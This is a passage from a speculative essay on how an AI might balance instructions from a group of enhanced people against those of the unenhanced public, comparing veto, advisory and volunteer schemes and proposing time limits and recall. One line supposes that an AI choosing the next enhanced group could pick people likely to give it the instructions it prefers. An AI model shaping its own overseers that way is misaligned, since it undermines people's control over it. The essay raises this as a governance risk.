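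The enhanced and the unenhanced could also come to want quite different futures. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, that a great future must be recognisably human in its values, with the view that a great future must be radically different from humanity today. The two sides agree on avoiding obvious catastrophes but might disagree deeply on what should follow. If enhancement moved most of the thousand enhanced people towards the second view, they would be bargaining with the public over whether unenhanced people should keep shaping the future at all.

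Threats are another danger. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over his resources. Bob is worse off than if he had never met her, whether or not he gives in. The enhanced could similarly threaten to withhold a cure that only they understood. A designer should want rules against such threats in place before bargaining starts, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether rules that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

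They also list two conditions that would spoil trade even among honest people. If only a few people hold power, they may not include anyone with the best views. And if decisions are made by majority vote, the majority may ban things that it cares little about but that a minority values highly. An AI would create the first problem if it listened only to the thousand, and could create the second if it listened only to a public majority.

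### Offering enhancement to everyone

The most attractive long-term remedy is to make enhancement safe, free and available to anyone. The enhanced might then stop being a minority, and nobody could accuse the AI of following a privileged few. But the two groups could still end up further apart than before.

Suppose 40% of humanity supports lasting changes, and 85% of supporters and 40% of opponents accept the offer. About 58% of humanity is then enhanced. Even if nobody changes their mind, 59% of the enhanced are in favour, compared with 14% of those who refused. This 44-point gap is wider than the 35 points in the trial, and it exists only because people have sorted themselves by opinion.

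Enhancement could also make people disagree in new ways. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Some people might enhance their bodies, others might upload their minds and rebuild themselves in many different forms, and each might rely on a different AI adviser, so people who began with similar views could end up with very little in common.

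Meanwhile, refusing enhancement would become harder, even without a law against it. An office whose staff can all read a long contract in a minute has little reason to employ someone who needs an afternoon. Parents might agree to a procedure they dislike because they don't want their child to be the slowest in the class. The pressure is similar in a town with no buses, where most people end up buying a car even though they are free not to.

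If the AI defers to the enhanced, people also face political pressure to undergo the procedure, because even those who object to it most would need it to have a say in how the world is run. High uptake would then be poor evidence that people approve of enhancement. A designer can reduce this pressure by giving enhanced and unenhanced people equal votes, keeping public services usable by both, and forbidding employers to require enhancement unless a job really needs it. These protections have to be in place before most people are enhanced, because afterwards those who refuse may be too few to win them.

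The offer is more complicated for children, because an adult can wait and see how her neighbours fare, but embryo selection and gene editing have to happen before a child can express an opinion. The project could offer everyone the reversible forms first, such as a drug or an AI assistant. People who tried them would have a better idea of what they were accepting, and those who regretted it could stop.

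### Letting the groups live under separate rules

If the two groups can't agree, perhaps they can live under different rules. Forethought imagines one group turning the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense standards, while a second group, which wants to create as much happiness as possible, takes all the other galaxies humanity can reach. Each gets nearly everything it wants, because the first group cares mostly about what happens nearby and the second cares about quantity. Similarly, some regions on Earth could allow lasting changes to the mind while others ban them.

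This would work well for people who care mainly about their own lives. A man who wants to be free to make his marriage vow unbreakable can move to a region that allows it, and a woman who never wants to encounter such a vow can stay away. The AI doesn't have to decide which of them is right.

Separation helps less when one region's rules affect another. A company whose staff can't become bored or disloyal might outcompete every company in the region next door, until that region had to lift its ban or accept being poor. A person might also make her loyalty to her region permanent. She would then be unable to want to leave, so the right to move would be useless to her. Her children would grow up under rules they never chose. And people who think remaking the mind is a desecration will still object when it happens in another region.

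Some decisions can't be split. Everyone shares one atmosphere, and if one AI enforces all the borders, everyone shares that AI. The regions would have to agree on who may change its instructions, whether a region may create beings in order to hurt them, and what happens to a child who wants to leave. Even a plan to let everybody go their own way needs common rules about where one group's freedom ends, and separation doesn't settle a disagreement about those rules.

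### Keeping the arrangement reversible

None of these methods is sure to work, and a designer could easily choose the wrong one, so any plan that gives enhanced people power over an AI should be easy to end. Yudkowsky likewise wanted CEV's starting design to avoid irreversible steps.

#### Time limits

The thousand's powers should end on a fixed date unless the unenhanced renew them. The thousand would then have to argue for keeping their powers, whereas without an end date the unenhanced would have to campaign against a group that is cleverer than they are and has the AI's attention. The AI should also treat a disputed or cancelled renewal vote as a refusal, so that the thousand gain nothing by disrupting it.

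*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends scheduled cycles for amending the rules that govern AI, public explanations, in plain language, of the choices between values, and petitions for change that the authorities must answer. A designer could apply all three to the thousand's rulings. For example, a petition with a million signatures might oblige the thousand to reconsider a ruling and publish an answer within three months.

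A time limit can't undo permanent changes that people have already made, so the AI could start by allowing only changes that doctors know how to reverse, and then allow permanent ones for a few volunteers. It should allow permanent changes for everyone only after a separate vote.

#### Recall

The unenhanced also need a way to dismiss the thousand before their term ends. Rost argues that people can delegate power safely only if they can monitor how it is used and take it back. He adds that people must be able to override an institution with the abilities they already have. The public might never be able to prove that the thousand had reasoned badly, so it should be able to recall them by a simple vote, without giving a reason.

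Dual approval should not apply to recall either. If both groups had to agree, the thousand could keep their power by voting against their own dismissal. This is a version of Yudkowsky's difficulty with compromise. It would be easy to overlook because requiring both groups to approve every major change sounds fair.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* raises a psychological problem.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI's authority stays legitimate only while people give it conditionally, but that few people would feel qualified to resist a judgement they believed to be superior. The public might likewise keep its power to recall the thousand but never feel entitled to use it. Automatic expiry helps because people then have to decide regularly whether to renew the thousand's authority, and voting no becomes normal.

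#### Who is enhanced next

The enhanced should have no control over who joins them. Suppose 75% of the first group supports lasting changes, so supporters outnumber opponents by three to one. If its members choose the next group and tend to pick people who think as they do, the ratio might double each time:

- second group: 6 to 1, or 86% support
- third group: 12 to 1, or 92% support
- fourth group: 24 to 1, or 96% support

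This could happen without anyone plotting it, because each group could sincerely believe that it was choosing the candidates with the best judgement. By the fourth group, the AI would hear almost no dissent, and might take the agreement as a sign that enhancement leads everyone to the same truth.

Unenhanced people should therefore run the lottery, set the grounds for excluding candidates and approve any change to the procedure. The thousand could advise on medical safety, where others can check their advice against results. The AI shouldn't make the selection either, since it could choose the people most likely to give it the instructions it prefers.

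### Three schemes compared

The schemes below combine the choices in different ways. In each, 40% of the public initially favours lasting changes, and no law yet restricts such changes.

| | Volunteers who direct | Random panel with a veto | Experts who advise, with ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | Open call | Lottery | Record of achievement |
| **Power** | Settle the rule | Block a rule, but not write one | Recommend a rule |
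| **Likely result** | The AI permits lasting changes | Depends on whether people who refuse enhancement keep their seats | A temporary ban, until explanation wins a majority for permission |
| **Greatest strength** | Can act on reasoning nobody else can follow | Can stop a dangerous mistake quickly | The public judges each conclusion |
| **Greatest weakness** | The public has no say | A veto can decide the matter by default | Slow, and fails at long distance |

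#### Volunteers who direct

At first, 55% of the volunteers favour permitting lasting changes. After a year of study and enhancement, 75% do, and the volunteers tell the AI to permit the changes. The AI does so although 60% of humanity objects.

This scheme would be the best of the three if the volunteers had better values than everyone else and could never explain why. But outsiders would have no good way to tell such a group from one whose values had drifted. Recall wouldn't help people who had already made permanent changes. A designer might let volunteers direct the AI on narrow technical matters, where failures are visible and reversible, but a permanent rule about human minds isn't one of those.

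#### A random panel with a veto

Choosing the panel by lottery removes most of the bias that comes from volunteering, provided that people who refuse enhancement keep their seats. Suppose the AI drafts a ban because most of humanity wants one, and the panel can block it by majority vote. Of the 1,000 people drawn, 400 support lasting changes. As in the earlier example, 240 supporters and 120 opponents accept enhancement, and half of those opponents then change their minds.

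If only the 360 enhanced people serve, 300 of them (83%) favour lasting changes and veto the ban. With no other law in place, the result is the same as with the volunteers. If all 1,000 people serve, 460 favour lasting changes, which is too few to block the ban.

So the veto is reasonably safe only with the mixed panel and limits on what a veto can do. The panel should have to identify a mistake that others can check, or else accept a hold that expires after a year. During any hold, the AI should stop people from making changes they can't undo. Otherwise, people who made such changes would be stuck with them whatever was decided later.

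#### Experts who advise, with ratification

Enhanced experts are unlikely to resemble the public. If they are like today's AI experts, they will be far more optimistic about their own technology. This matters less when they can only advise, because opponents can answer them, a random sample of people can hear both sides, and the public can vote on the same wording the experts approved. Since no law restricts lasting changes at first, the public would also have to vote on whether to ban them temporarily while the experts made their case. With 60% of people opposed to lasting changes, the ban would probably pass. It would stay in force until explanation had produced a majority for lifting it that was large enough to trust.

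This scheme comes closest to satisfying Rost's six tests, because people can judge each proposal without judging the experts' minds. But the public will sometimes reject good advice, and it can vote on only a few proposals a year. The experts would also partly control which questions reached the public, so anyone should be able to petition to add one.

For a rule that is permanent or affects everyone, ratification is clearly the best of the three options. In urgent cases, a mixed random panel could also impose the temporary hold.

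If the thousand are right about lasting changes, waiting for a vote to lift the ban may leave a woman who wants to be rid of her jealousy suffering needlessly for years. If they are wrong, waiting may save half a million people from a change that no later vote could reverse. That comparison favours waiting, but it might not if the proposal were a treatment for people who will die before the vote. The AI could then offer the treatment to those who ask for it, since the decision mainly affects their own lives, and let a vote decide the rule for everyone else.
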